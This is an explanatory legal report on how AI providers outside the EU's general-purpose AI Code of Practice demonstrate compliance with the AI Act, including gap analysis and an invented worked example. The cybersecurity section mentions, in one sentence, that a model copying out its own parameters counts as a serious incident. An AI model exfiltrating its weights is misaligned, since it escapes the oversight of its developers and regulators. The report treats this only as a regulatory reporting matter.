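# How AI providers outside the EU Code of Practice, or only partly inside it, prove compliance with the AI Act

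## The duties on general-purpose AI models and the Code written to meet them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Its fifth chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many kinds of task and that companies build into products. Companies that supply these models in the EU must document them and respect copyright, and those with the most capable models must also manage the risks. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office.

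In July 2025 a group of independent experts delivered the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out concrete measures for meeting most of the duties. Most large developers signed it. Meta did not, and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed one of its three chapters. Both companies have the same legal duties as the signatories, but wherever they have not signed, they need another way to prove compliance.

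### Which models, and whose

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition has no measurable threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give one. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large body of data typically takes about that much. The Commission chose computation as its measure because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it rises with both model size and the amount of training data.

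The number is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is well over the threshold, but it falls outside the definition if it can only transcribe speech. A smaller model would fall inside if it were unusually versatile. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so in practice they are close to binding for a company planning a release.

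The Act defines a class of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so their failures or misuse could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Because the capability test compares a model with the most advanced ones, it becomes harder to meet as those improve. The 10²⁵ figure stays the same until the Commission amends it, and it was still in force in July 2026, when the Commission last updated its questions and answers on the Code.

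The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. They apply wherever the provider is based. "Placing on the market" covers offering a model as a download, through a cloud service or programming interface, or as a chatbot on a website. It can also cover internal use, if a company runs the model in a process that is essential to a service it sells to others. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's host. A developer can avoid the duties by clearly ruling out distribution and use in the EU. If another firm still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that firm becomes the provider instead.

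The European Commission considers a company that adapts someone else's model to be a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. A company that crosses the threshold must provide documentation, a copyright policy and a training-data summary only for what it changed, but if the original had systemic risk, it must also meet all the safety duties. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few adaptations would come near the threshold, so for now the duties fall almost entirely on original developers.

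### What providers owe

Every provider has the four duties in Article 53(1), whose current text appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and the evaluation results, and give this to the AI Office on request. The European Commission lists the model's architecture, training data, computing resources and energy consumption among the contents. The provider must also give a separate set of documents to downstream developers, the companies that want to build the model into their own products, without waiting for the AI Office to ask. These companies need to know what the model can and cannot do, partly because they have their own duties under the Act.

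The other two duties concern the material used to train the model. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rightsholders opt their works out of text and data mining. The policy must cover, in particular, how the provider detects and respects those opt-outs. The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office. This is the only one of the four duties that requires the provider to make information public.

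Article 54 also requires companies based outside the EU, which include most of the largest developers, to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a model there. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the representative must verify that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has met its obligations, and must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

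The first duty for providers of models with systemic risk is to notify the European Commission. Under Article 52, they must do so within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the main training run begins. The notification is therefore often due before the model has been trained. It must state the estimated computation to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it.

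A provider may use the notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and the Commission rules out the argument that the provider's safeguards make the model safe. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses the risk, and the safeguards fall under the duty to mitigate it. Making the argument does not suspend the provider's other duties. A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk without the provider's cooperation.

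Article 55 then imposes four duties of substance. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Providers must assess and mitigate risk throughout a model's life, which the Commission considers to begin with the main training run, before any release.

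### Relief for open-source models

Providers need not prepare either set of documentation or appoint a representative for a model they release under a free and open-source licence, provided that they also publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. They must still produce the copyright policy and the training-data summary, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it.

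The European Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate licence once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. A provider also loses the open-source exemptions if it makes money from access indirectly, for instance by offering the model only on its own website and showing advertisements there. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

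None of this relief applies to models with systemic risk, so a company that gives such a model away has the same duties as one that sells access to it.

### The Code and its three chapters

The duties in Articles 53 and 55, such as to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", are short and general, so Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that fill in the detail. Work on the code for general-purpose AI models began in July 2024. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote it over three rounds of consultation. By the European Commission's count, more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and the member states took part, and the experts worked through over 1,600 written submissions. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the experts delivered it on 10 July, about three weeks before the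 duties began to apply.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters by different authors. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for recording the information that the two documentation duties require. The Copyright chapter helps providers meet the duty to have a copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter sets out practices for managing systemic risk under Article 55, so it is relevant only to the few companies that have models with systemic risk. A provider without such a model can sign only the first two chapters and still count as a full signatory. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Code contains twelve commitments.

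On 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began, the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reported. The AI Board, on which the member states sit, reached the same conclusion in its own assessment. The endorsement lets providers use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it does not make the Code's measures law. The Commission maintains that the Code creates no obligations beyond the Act's.

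Three duties have no chapter in the Code, and the training-data summary is the easiest of them to get wrong. The European Commission dealt with it separately in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), two weeks after the Code appeared. Every provider must use that template, whether or not it signed the Copyright chapter. The Code can seem to cover the summary because the Commission describes the Transparency and Copyright chapters as a way to meet the obligations "under Article 53", which taken literally would include the summary, and because Article 56 lists the summary's level of detail among the issues that codes should cover.

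The duties to notify under Article 52 and to appoint a representative under Article 54 are more clearly outside a code's scope, because the Act lets providers rely on a code only for the duties in Articles 53(1) and 55(1). Meta and OpenAI are therefore in the same position on both duties, as they are on the summary.

Duty by duty, the match looks like this. The open-source relief in the third column applies only to models without systemic risk.

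| Duty | Article | Open-source relief | Chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | 53(1)(a) | Yes | Transparency |
| Information for downstream developers | 53(1)(b) | Yes | Transparency |
| Copyright policy | 53(1)(c) | No | Copyright |
| Training-data summary | 53(1)(d) | No | None (Commission template) |
| EU representative | 54 | Yes | None |
| Notification of a systemic-risk model | 52 | No | None |
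| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | 55(1) | No | Safety and Security |

### The timetable, and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and a company that has released a new model in the EU since then has owed them from the day of release. The European Commission could not enforce them, by fines or otherwise, until 2 August 2026. It promised that during that first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, but it made no such promise to companies outside the Code.

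Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) attributes this deadline to Article 111(3), a special rule for older models. The Commission's guidelines count everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model. A company that keeps refining a model released in early 2025 therefore seems to keep the later deadline until it trains a new one from scratch.

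In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, less than a week before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the three dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, so the thresholds and duties for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55 also remain the same.

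The Omnibus changed the legal standing of codes. It removed the Commission's power under the old Article 56(6) to approve a code by an implementing act, a binding legal measure, and so give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking the AI Board's opinion into account, and publishes the result, much as it did with the existing Code in 2025. The lawmakers' stated reason was that codes have limited legal effect and carry no presumption of conformity, so regulators need not assume that a company following one obeys the law.

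Despite the change, Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which deal with companies outside the Code, still refer to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one no longer exists. Under Recital 41 of the Omnibus, part of its explanatory preamble, providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate", which is presumably what "approved" now means. The recital cites Article 54(2), a provision about authorised representatives, but this must be an error for Article 55(2).

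## What the Act and the Commission's guidelines ask of providers outside the Code, 2024 to 2025

The AI Act contains two sentences about providers that do not follow a code of practice. The last sentence of Article 53(4) covers all providers of general-purpose models, and the last sentence of Article 55(2) covers providers of models with systemic risk. The legislators wrote both in 2024, a year before the Code existed, and the Omnibus did not change them. Almost all other guidance for providers outside the Code comes from the Commission, which published its guidelines and a set of answers about signing the Code in July 2025.

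### Articles 53(4) and 55(2), clause by clause

Under Article 53(4), in the text the European Commission displays, providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance with the four duties in Article 53(1) until there is a harmonised standard. Relying on a code is therefore optional, and the code serves as evidence of compliance. A provider that follows the Copyright chapter can point to it to show that its copyright policy is good enough, but Article 53(1) requires the policy with or without a code.

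Providers can also show compliance through harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU publishes in its Official Journal. A provider that complies with one gains a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers, so the provider must be treated as compliant unless the Commission can show otherwise. Nobody could take this route in July 2025. In its guidelines, the Commission described standards for these duties as still to come, and said it could adopt its own "common specifications" if the standardisation bodies were late or did poor work.

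Under the Act, providers that do not adhere to an approved code, or do not comply with a harmonised standard, "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

The "or" is loosely drafted. Read literally, it would require alternative means of compliance even from a signatory that follows the whole Code, because that company still does not comply with a harmonised standard. The opening sentence about codes would then be pointless, so the legislators must have meant providers that do neither. Recital 117 of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) supports this reading. It says providers may use alternative means when there is no code or standard, or when they choose not to rely on one. A company therefore does not have to justify staying outside the Code or show that the Code was unsuitable for it.

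"Adhere" is a vaguer word than "sign". A company that signed the Code and then ignored it would not really be adhering to it, so it would presumably need alternative means as well. A company that follows every measure in the Code but never signs is harder to classify. The Act does not settle the question, but the Commission appears to treat such a company as an outsider. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page introducing the guidelines and the filing process, lists a compliance report for providers "who have not signed" the Code.

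"Shall demonstrate" puts the burden on the provider, which has to explain how it complies even if the Commission has found no fault. Because the means must be "adequate", the provider must show that its measures are sufficient as well as list them. The Commission judges whether they are sufficient, and the sentence gives national authorities, the AI Board and private auditors no role in that judgement.

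Article 55(2), as reproduced in *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* by Prighter, a firm that represents non-EU companies under EU law, repeats all three sentences for the safety duties in Article 55(1). Because the Act treats the two sets of duties separately, the developer of a model with systemic risk must prove compliance with both but can do so in a different way for each. This allows a developer to sign only part of the Code.

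### What the two articles leave open

Neither article defines "adequate". The natural reading is that a provider's means are adequate if they fulfil the duty in question, but this doesn't settle what is adequate when the duty is as open as assessing and mitigating "possible systemic risks". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, comes closer to setting a test for codes, because it requires the Commission to check them against the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission has no comparable instructions for assessing a single company's measures and no duty to publish what it decides.

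The Act also prescribes no form for alternative means and no procedure by which the Commission approves or rejects them. By contrast, it has a section on conformity assessment and certificates for high-risk AI systems, some of which must pass a check by an independent testing body before they go on sale. The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for such checks on the systems it supervises. A general-purpose model needs no such check, so a company outside the Code can release one without asking permission, but it never receives a certificate that it could show to a customer or a court.

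There is also no deadline for a provider to submit its proof of compliance by alternative means, or for the Commission to respond. Legislators did set time limits elsewhere. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and the Omnibus gives the AI Office four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request about an AI system under its supervision. Nothing in the two articles makes the Commission's silence count as consent.

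### The duty and the proof

Developers of models above the threshold for systemic risk must protect them against cyberattack, whether or not they have signed the Safety and Security chapter. A signatory can point to the chapter's sixth commitment, which deals with cybersecurity, while a non-signatory has to describe its own security and explain why it is good enough. If someone steals a model's parameters, either developer must report it, because the Commission considers a serious cybersecurity breach to be a "serious incident" under the Act. The Commission treats a model copying out its own parameters the same way. The duty to report comes from Article 55, so it applies even to developers that never accepted the Code.

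A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code has therefore not automatically broken the Act, and a company whose measures differ from the Code's may be fully compliant. Because codes carry no presumption of conformity, the Commission can still find that a signatory has failed in its duties under the Act.

A company might also handle risks very well but keep no usable account of how it does so. It would meet the duties in Article 55(1) but arguably breach Article 55(2), under which it "shall demonstrate" its means of compliance. The Commission did not address that case in its guidelines.

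Article 53(3) requires every provider to cooperate "as necessary" with the Commission when it uses its powers. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers choose how to prove that they meet other duties, but providers cannot opt out of dealing with the AI Office.

### What the Commission asked of outsiders

The Commission states in paragraph 95 of its guidelines that providers outside the Code "will have to report the measures they have implemented to the AI Office". It also expects them to explain how those measures ensure compliance with the Act, and suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with the Code's.

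The guidelines give the gap analysis only as an example ("for instance"), so a company could instead organise its explanation around the articles of the Act. Under the guidelines, the AI Office may also consider whether a provider has implemented relevant technical standards when it assesses compliance, including on cybersecurity, accountability and governance. The Commission mentions harmonised standards "in particular", which implies that others can count too. A provider outside the Code could therefore rely partly on, for example, an established information-security standard, although the Commission names none and such a standard would bring no presumption of conformity.

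Paragraph 95 is in one respect broader than the Act. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require providers outside the Code to prove compliance with the duties in Articles 53(1) and 55(1) respectively, while the Commission expects them to show how they meet their obligations under the whole of Chapter V. A company that followed paragraph 95 to the letter would report on the duties that the Code covers and also on others, such as notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk and appointing an EU representative.

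The Commission has not set a date for the report, and its descriptions of the report differ. Its guidelines refer to measures the company has "implemented", while its web page refers to how the company "intend[s] to comply", which sounds more like a plan filed before release. A cautious provider would file early and update the report later.

Companies submit these reports through EU SEND, a secure platform for sending documents to the AI Office. The Commission's list of what belongs there includes some items for all providers, such as notifications of models with systemic risk and reports of serious incidents. Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter also file a framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, and a report on each model. Outsiders file their compliance report instead. The list contains no regular filing under the Code for signatories whose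 models pose no systemic risk, but on paper an outsider with the same kind of model, even a small developer, seems to owe a report, because paragraph 95 makes no exception for less powerful models.

Providers outside the Code may also face more requests for information and for access to their models so that the AI Office can evaluate them. These requests can come at any point in a model's life, including before its release. The Commission says this is because it will have "less of an understanding" of how these companies comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to a model. It repeats both the warning and the reason almost word for word in its answers on signing.

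If the AI Office sends providers outside the Code more requests only because it knows less about them, and not because they declined to sign, then an outside provider that files as much detail as a signatory should not receive more requests. By the same logic, a signatory that files thin reports should receive more. The Commission did not draw either conclusion in the guidelines, but an outside provider could fairly argue the first to the AI Office, which gives it a practical reason to file a detailed report.

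### The first year

The guidelines also cover the period just after the duties began in August 2025. Most of the leniency they offered for that period, including all the measures described here, applied whether or not a provider had signed the Code. The AI Office invited providers to contact it immediately. It asked providers that were training or planning a model and foresaw difficulties to explain how and when they would comply. It promised particular consideration to companies releasing their first model with systemic risk. For models already on the market, the Commission did not require retraining where this was impossible or where recovering the data would be a disproportionate burden, as long as the provider disclosed and justified the gap in its copyright policy and training-data summary.

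The Commission also acknowledged that the market for external evaluators, the outside experts who test models, was still developing and that their methods might at first be inconsistent. This particularly affects providers outside the Code, because an independent test is one of the more obvious ways to show that their measures work, and in 2025 there was no agreed way to run one. The AI Office said it might work towards a common approach.

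In paragraph 115 of its guidelines, the Commission recognises that providers might not be able to carry out every measure immediately, whether it came from a code or was an "alternative adequate" one. But its tolerance of delays was to end when its enforcement powers began, and the guidelines do not distinguish between signatories and other providers on this point.

During the same months the AI Office encouraged "close informal cooperation" while models were still in training. It also said it expects providers of models with systemic risk to report proactively, whether under the Code or as part of their alternative means of showing compliance. A company that stays out of the Code and waits for a formal demand is therefore not doing what the Commission asked, even if it then answers in full.

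### What the Commission offered signatories

The Commission promised signatories that it would focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code, so they know roughly what the AI Office will check. It also told them to expect "increased trust" from itself and others because they are open about their measures. These benefits apply chapter by chapter, so a company that opts out of one chapter loses them for the duties that chapter covers.

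The good-faith promise appears in the answers on signing. If signatories do not fully carry out their commitments "immediately after signing", the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider them to have broken those commitments. It will instead regard them as acting in good faith and help them to catch up, because the Code was only weeks old and some measures, above all the cybersecurity ones, take time. The promise covers only commitments under the Code, so it does not apply to providers who have not signed, and it does not postpone any duty under the Act. The Commission's web page also offers AI Office support to all providers, but "especially" to signatories.

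Last, the Commission may treat commitments that a provider has carried out in line with the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. A provider outside the Code has no such commitments, though sound measures could presumably still affect how serious an infringement is.

Side by side, the treatment on paper looks like this:

| Matter | Signatory | Provider outside the Code | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
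| Duties in Articles 53 and 55 | Apply in full | Apply in full | Act |
| Way of proving compliance | Adherence to the Code | Alternative adequate means | Act |
| Presumption of conformity | None | None | Act |
| Regular filings, model with systemic risk | Framework and model reports | Compliance report | Code; guidelines |
| Regular filings, other models | None listed | Compliance report | Commission web page; guidelines |
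| Focus of enforcement | Adherence to the Code | Not stated | Guidelines |
| Requests for information and model access | Possible | Possibly more | Guidelines |
| Measures unfinished just after August 2025 | Assumption of good faith; invitation to contact the AI Office | Invitation to contact the AI Office | Answers on signing; guidelines |
| Commitments under the Code as mitigation of a fine | Possible | Not available | Act; guidelines |

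### How much of this binds anyone

The top three rows of the table are law, but most of the others are not. The Commission said in an April 2025 consultation paper, hosted by the think tank Open Future (2025), that the guidelines would be "non-binding". The answers on signing the Code are even less formal, since they are a page on the Commission's website.

The wording also varies in strength. The Commission "will focus" its enforcement on signatories' adherence to the Code, which is close to a promise. It only "may" reduce fines, and providers outside the Code only "may" receive more requests for information. Signing the Code does not exempt a provider from these requests or from model evaluations, because the Commission's powers to carry them out apply to all providers.

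The possible reduction of fines has a firmer legal basis than the guidelines' wording suggests, because Article 101(1) of the Act requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in codes of practice when it sets a fine. The guidelines refer to commitments "implemented" and make the effect depend on the circumstances. A signatory could rely on the Act to insist that the Commission consider its commitments, but not to insist on a particular reduction.

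The Commission says that providers outside the Code "will have to report" their measures, which it phrases as an obligation, but the Act does not mention a report. The Act does require these providers to demonstrate their means of compliance "for assessment by the Commission", and it is hard to see how the Commission could assess something it has not received. The obligation to give the Commission some kind of account therefore seems well founded, but its form and timing are the Commission's preferences. A provider can decline to write a gap analysis without breaking any rule if it proves its compliance in another way, but it takes a much larger risk if it sends nothing and waits to see whether the AI Office asks.

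The guidelines bind the Commission to some degree, and more than they bind companies. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines in an individual case unless it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment. The case concerned guidelines on fines, but the principle is general. If the Commission ignored a signatory's adherence to the Code, or refused to consider any alternative to it, the provider concerned could rely on the guidelines in court.

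The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines since July 2025. In May 2026 the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the edition of 18 July 2025. A client briefing, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April and 18 July. But it describes the content of the 2025 text, including the computing threshold, and the second date is exactly a year after the original, so this is probably a mistake and not a new edition. The Commission did commit to reviewing the guidelines when practical experience or changes in technology made that necessary, and the law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), expected them to evolve.

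The AI Office has answered further questions in a separate document, described in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, instead of rewriting the guidelines. Paragraph 99 of the guidelines is now out of date because it still mentions the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU, which the Omnibus abolished. That power could have given the Code force beyond the companies that signed it, so its removal makes the position of providers outside the Code a little safer.

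### The complaint about uncertainty

A lawyer advising a company outside the Code can object that the company must prove its means of compliance are adequate when nobody has defined "adequate". The Commission will judge that proof, and it also wrote the guidelines, runs the investigations and sets the fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company cannot get a binding ruling in advance. It might file a careful report, hear nothing for two years, and then learn from an enforcement decision that one of its measures had never been adequate. The lawyer could also invoke legal certainty, a general principle of EU law, and argue that although companies may formally prove compliance another way, the risks of doing so push them towards a code that is supposed to be voluntary.

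Signatories to the Code also have no guarantee that they comply with the Act. They get no presumption of conformity, so a signatory can learn late that it fell short, and whether it has followed the Code properly is open to dispute. Much of the uncertainty comes from the Act's duties, which are broad for all providers. A detailed test of adequacy would reduce that uncertainty, but it would amount to a second code and leave less freedom to companies that want to do things differently.

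The Code also helps companies that have not signed it. The Commission and the AI Board have both found it adequate, so non-signatories know one level of protection that is enough. If a non-signatory's measure achieves as much as the Code's equivalent, the Commission would struggle to explain why it is inadequate. A company that finds the uncertainty intolerable can sign the Code, which would at least reduce the uncertainty to what signatories face. There is no deadline for signing. A senior executive completes a form and emails it to the AI Office, and the company can withdraw at any time.

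This is a good answer for a company whose practices already resemble the Code's. It is much weaker for one that stayed out because it finds the Code too demanding. That company knows that the Code's level suffices, but not how far below it the legal minimum lies, which it needs to know if it wants to do less than the Code requires. Informal talks with the AI Office may give it some idea, but nothing in the guidelines makes an official's informal view binding on the Commission later. The Code can also change. The AI Office will review it at least every two years and has promised to share any updated text with signatories for their consideration. It made no such promise to outsiders, who may have to redo their comparisons after an update.

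There are signs that the AI Office has settled on the Code as its reference. In December 2026, Andreas Mätzler, the lawyer who founded Prighter, described the Office's expectation in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as signing the Code or "complying with its three chapters another way". That is more predictable than an undefined test of adequacy, but it differs from the Act's requirement, which is that providers outside the Code comply with Articles 53 and 55. The Act does not mention the chapters of any code.

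## How a gap analysis against the Code is done

In a gap analysis, a company compares its own measures with the Code's in a table and explains, wherever they differ, why it still meets the Act. The Commission suggested the method in its guidelines but did not supply a template, and no provider appears to have published a finished analysis. Companies have little reason to publish one, because an honest analysis would describe the company's security and list its weak points.

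Outsiders have published comparisons that resemble a gap analysis. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, collected quotations from companies' documents that relate to the measures in the Safety and Security chapter, and listed the measures for which they found fewer than three. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers' practices, including those of Meta and xAI, with the Code's rule on outside evaluators. The Institute's companion table, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), does the same for elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. These comparisons depend on what companies disclose, so a company that says nothing about a measure may still follow it. They also don't include the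 legal argument that a provider has to make.

### From the legal duty to a finished row

The company starts by listing its duties under Articles 53(1) and 55(1) of the Act, splitting up any that combine several requirements. Article 55(1)(c), for example, requires providers to track serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay". These need separate entries because a company might keep excellent records but report late. The list should also include the training-data summary, the EU representative and the notification of a systemic-risk model, which a company that started from the Code would miss.

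Next, the company lists the Code's measures under each duty. This is mostly clerical work, because the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) cites the relevant articles of the Act at the head of each of its ten commitments. The Act also requires extra technical documentation for models with systemic risk, which the Code covers in Measure 10.1 of that chapter instead of in the Transparency chapter. A company that compared its documentation only with the Transparency chapter would miss this requirement.

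The company also has to separate what signatories "will" do from what the Code encourages. Signatories must have a copyright policy, but the Code only encourages them to publish a summary of it, so a company that publishes none has no gap to explain. The same goes for lists of examples. The safety chapter lists eleven ways of monitoring a model after release, and signatories must take them into account but don't have to adopt all of them.

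Then the company enters its own measure and the evidence for it, in enough detail for an official to check. "We protect our models with strict access controls" is too vague to check, but an official can compare "since March 2026, two employees must approve any copying of the model's parameters" with an access log. A written policy is weaker evidence than a log because it shows only what the company intended.

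The company marks each row as the same as the Code, equivalent, weaker or absent. "Equivalent" needs the most care because it means that the company reaches the same result by different means, so it has to name the result and show that it gets there. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* accepts this idea for signatories too, in a recital that recognises "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" achieved more efficiently by alternative means. Signatories may also replace most of the listed security measures with others that achieve the same objective, provided they justify the change in their report on the model. That justification is in effect a small gap analysis, and a non-signatory can copy its form.

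For every row marked weaker or absent, the company has to justify the gap or close it. The justification has to refer to the duty in the Act. Suppose a company reports incidents within seven days and the Code's deadline is two. It has to show that seven days is "without undue delay", as the Act requires. Arguing that two days is excessive would not prove compliance, and neither would showing that competitors are just as slow, because they may be breaking the law too. If the company finds no good justification, it can adopt the Code's measure or compensate with another that deals with the same risk.

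The analysis describes one model at one time, so the company has to update it. Non-signatories can use the Code's triggers to decide when. Signatories revise their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, whether through further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use. They also revise it when people start using the model in new ways, after serious incidents or near misses (including those involving similar models), and when better testing methods cast doubt on earlier results. If a signatory plans the change, it must finish the revision before releasing the new version.

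### OpenAI's account as a model of format

OpenAI signed the Code and so does not need a gap analysis, but its public documents help show what one might look like. It published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The paper explains how OpenAI's practices fit the Code, mostly by pointing to other documents. These include its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it has handled severe risks since 2023, and its system cards, the reports it publishes with major models. The paper also cites OpenAI's network of outside testers and its work with government institutes in the United States and Britain. A good part of the text concerns a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

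OpenAI's post ties its claims to named documents that an official can look up, and a non-signatory could usefully do the same. But the post is a narrative rather than a measure-by-measure account of the Code, so a reader cannot tell which document meets which commitment. It also omits copyright, although OpenAI signed that chapter. A signatory can leave these things out of a public post, but if a non-signatory filed something similar as its compliance report, the AI Office itself would have to make the comparison with the Code.

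OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a better example to follow. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May as an explanation of how its safety practices align with new legal requirements. The framework names the laws it is meant to satisfy, then largely follows the order of the Code's safety chapter, from identifying risks to security, model reports and updates. Its definition of cyber offence repeats the Code's almost word for word, which makes that row of the gap analysis easy to match.

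OpenAI also acknowledges a gap in its framework. Signatories must assess at least four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI defines three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand.

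In a gap analysis, an analyst would mark this row "absent" and note the reason. The reason makes sense for mitigation, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI decides that the risk of manipulation is acceptable, which is the purpose of the tiers. However, the published framework is only a summary, and the full version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may include more detail.

OpenAI promises to report incidents "within the required deadlines" without specifying them. A signatory can write that because the Code sets deadlines. The only deadline for a non-signatory is the Act's "without undue delay", so it has to choose its own time limits and justify them.

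### A worked example

The company Northmere and its measures below are invented, but the Code's requirements are real. Northmere is based outside the EU and has signed none of the Code's three chapters. In October 2026 it began selling access to a language model that it had trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. It keeps the model's parameters secret, which are the learned numbers needed to run a copy of the model. The table shows six of the dozens of rows that a complete analysis would have.

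| Duty | The Code's measure | Northmere's measure and evidence | Mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | Every item on the standard form; old versions kept until ten years after release | Own template with every item; ten-year archive | Same | Nothing to justify |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Web crawlers obey robots.txt and other recognised machine-readable opt-outs | Crawler obeys robots.txt only; crawler logs | Weaker | Not defensible; Northmere must change the crawler |
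| Model evaluation, Article 55(1)(a) | Independent outside evaluators for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Outside evaluators for three risks, own staff for manipulation; test reports and transcripts | Absent for one risk | Defensible |
| Cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) | Defence against a ten-person professional team with €1 million, and against insiders; background checks | Same goal, but no checks on contractors in one country; access logs, simulated theft | Weaker | Repaired by a compensating measure |
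| Incident reporting, Article 55(1)(c) | First report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | First report within 7 days in every case; written procedure, drill records | Partly stronger, partly weaker | Northmere adopts the two shorter deadlines |
| Risk assessment, Article 55(1)(b) | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models, and after material changes | Full assessment before each new version, about every ten weeks; dated reports | Equivalent | Northmere adds a trigger for outside events |

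#### Documentation

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) allows signatories to use the standard form or their own format, as long as they record everything the form covers. Northmere's use of its own template is therefore not a difference from the Code.

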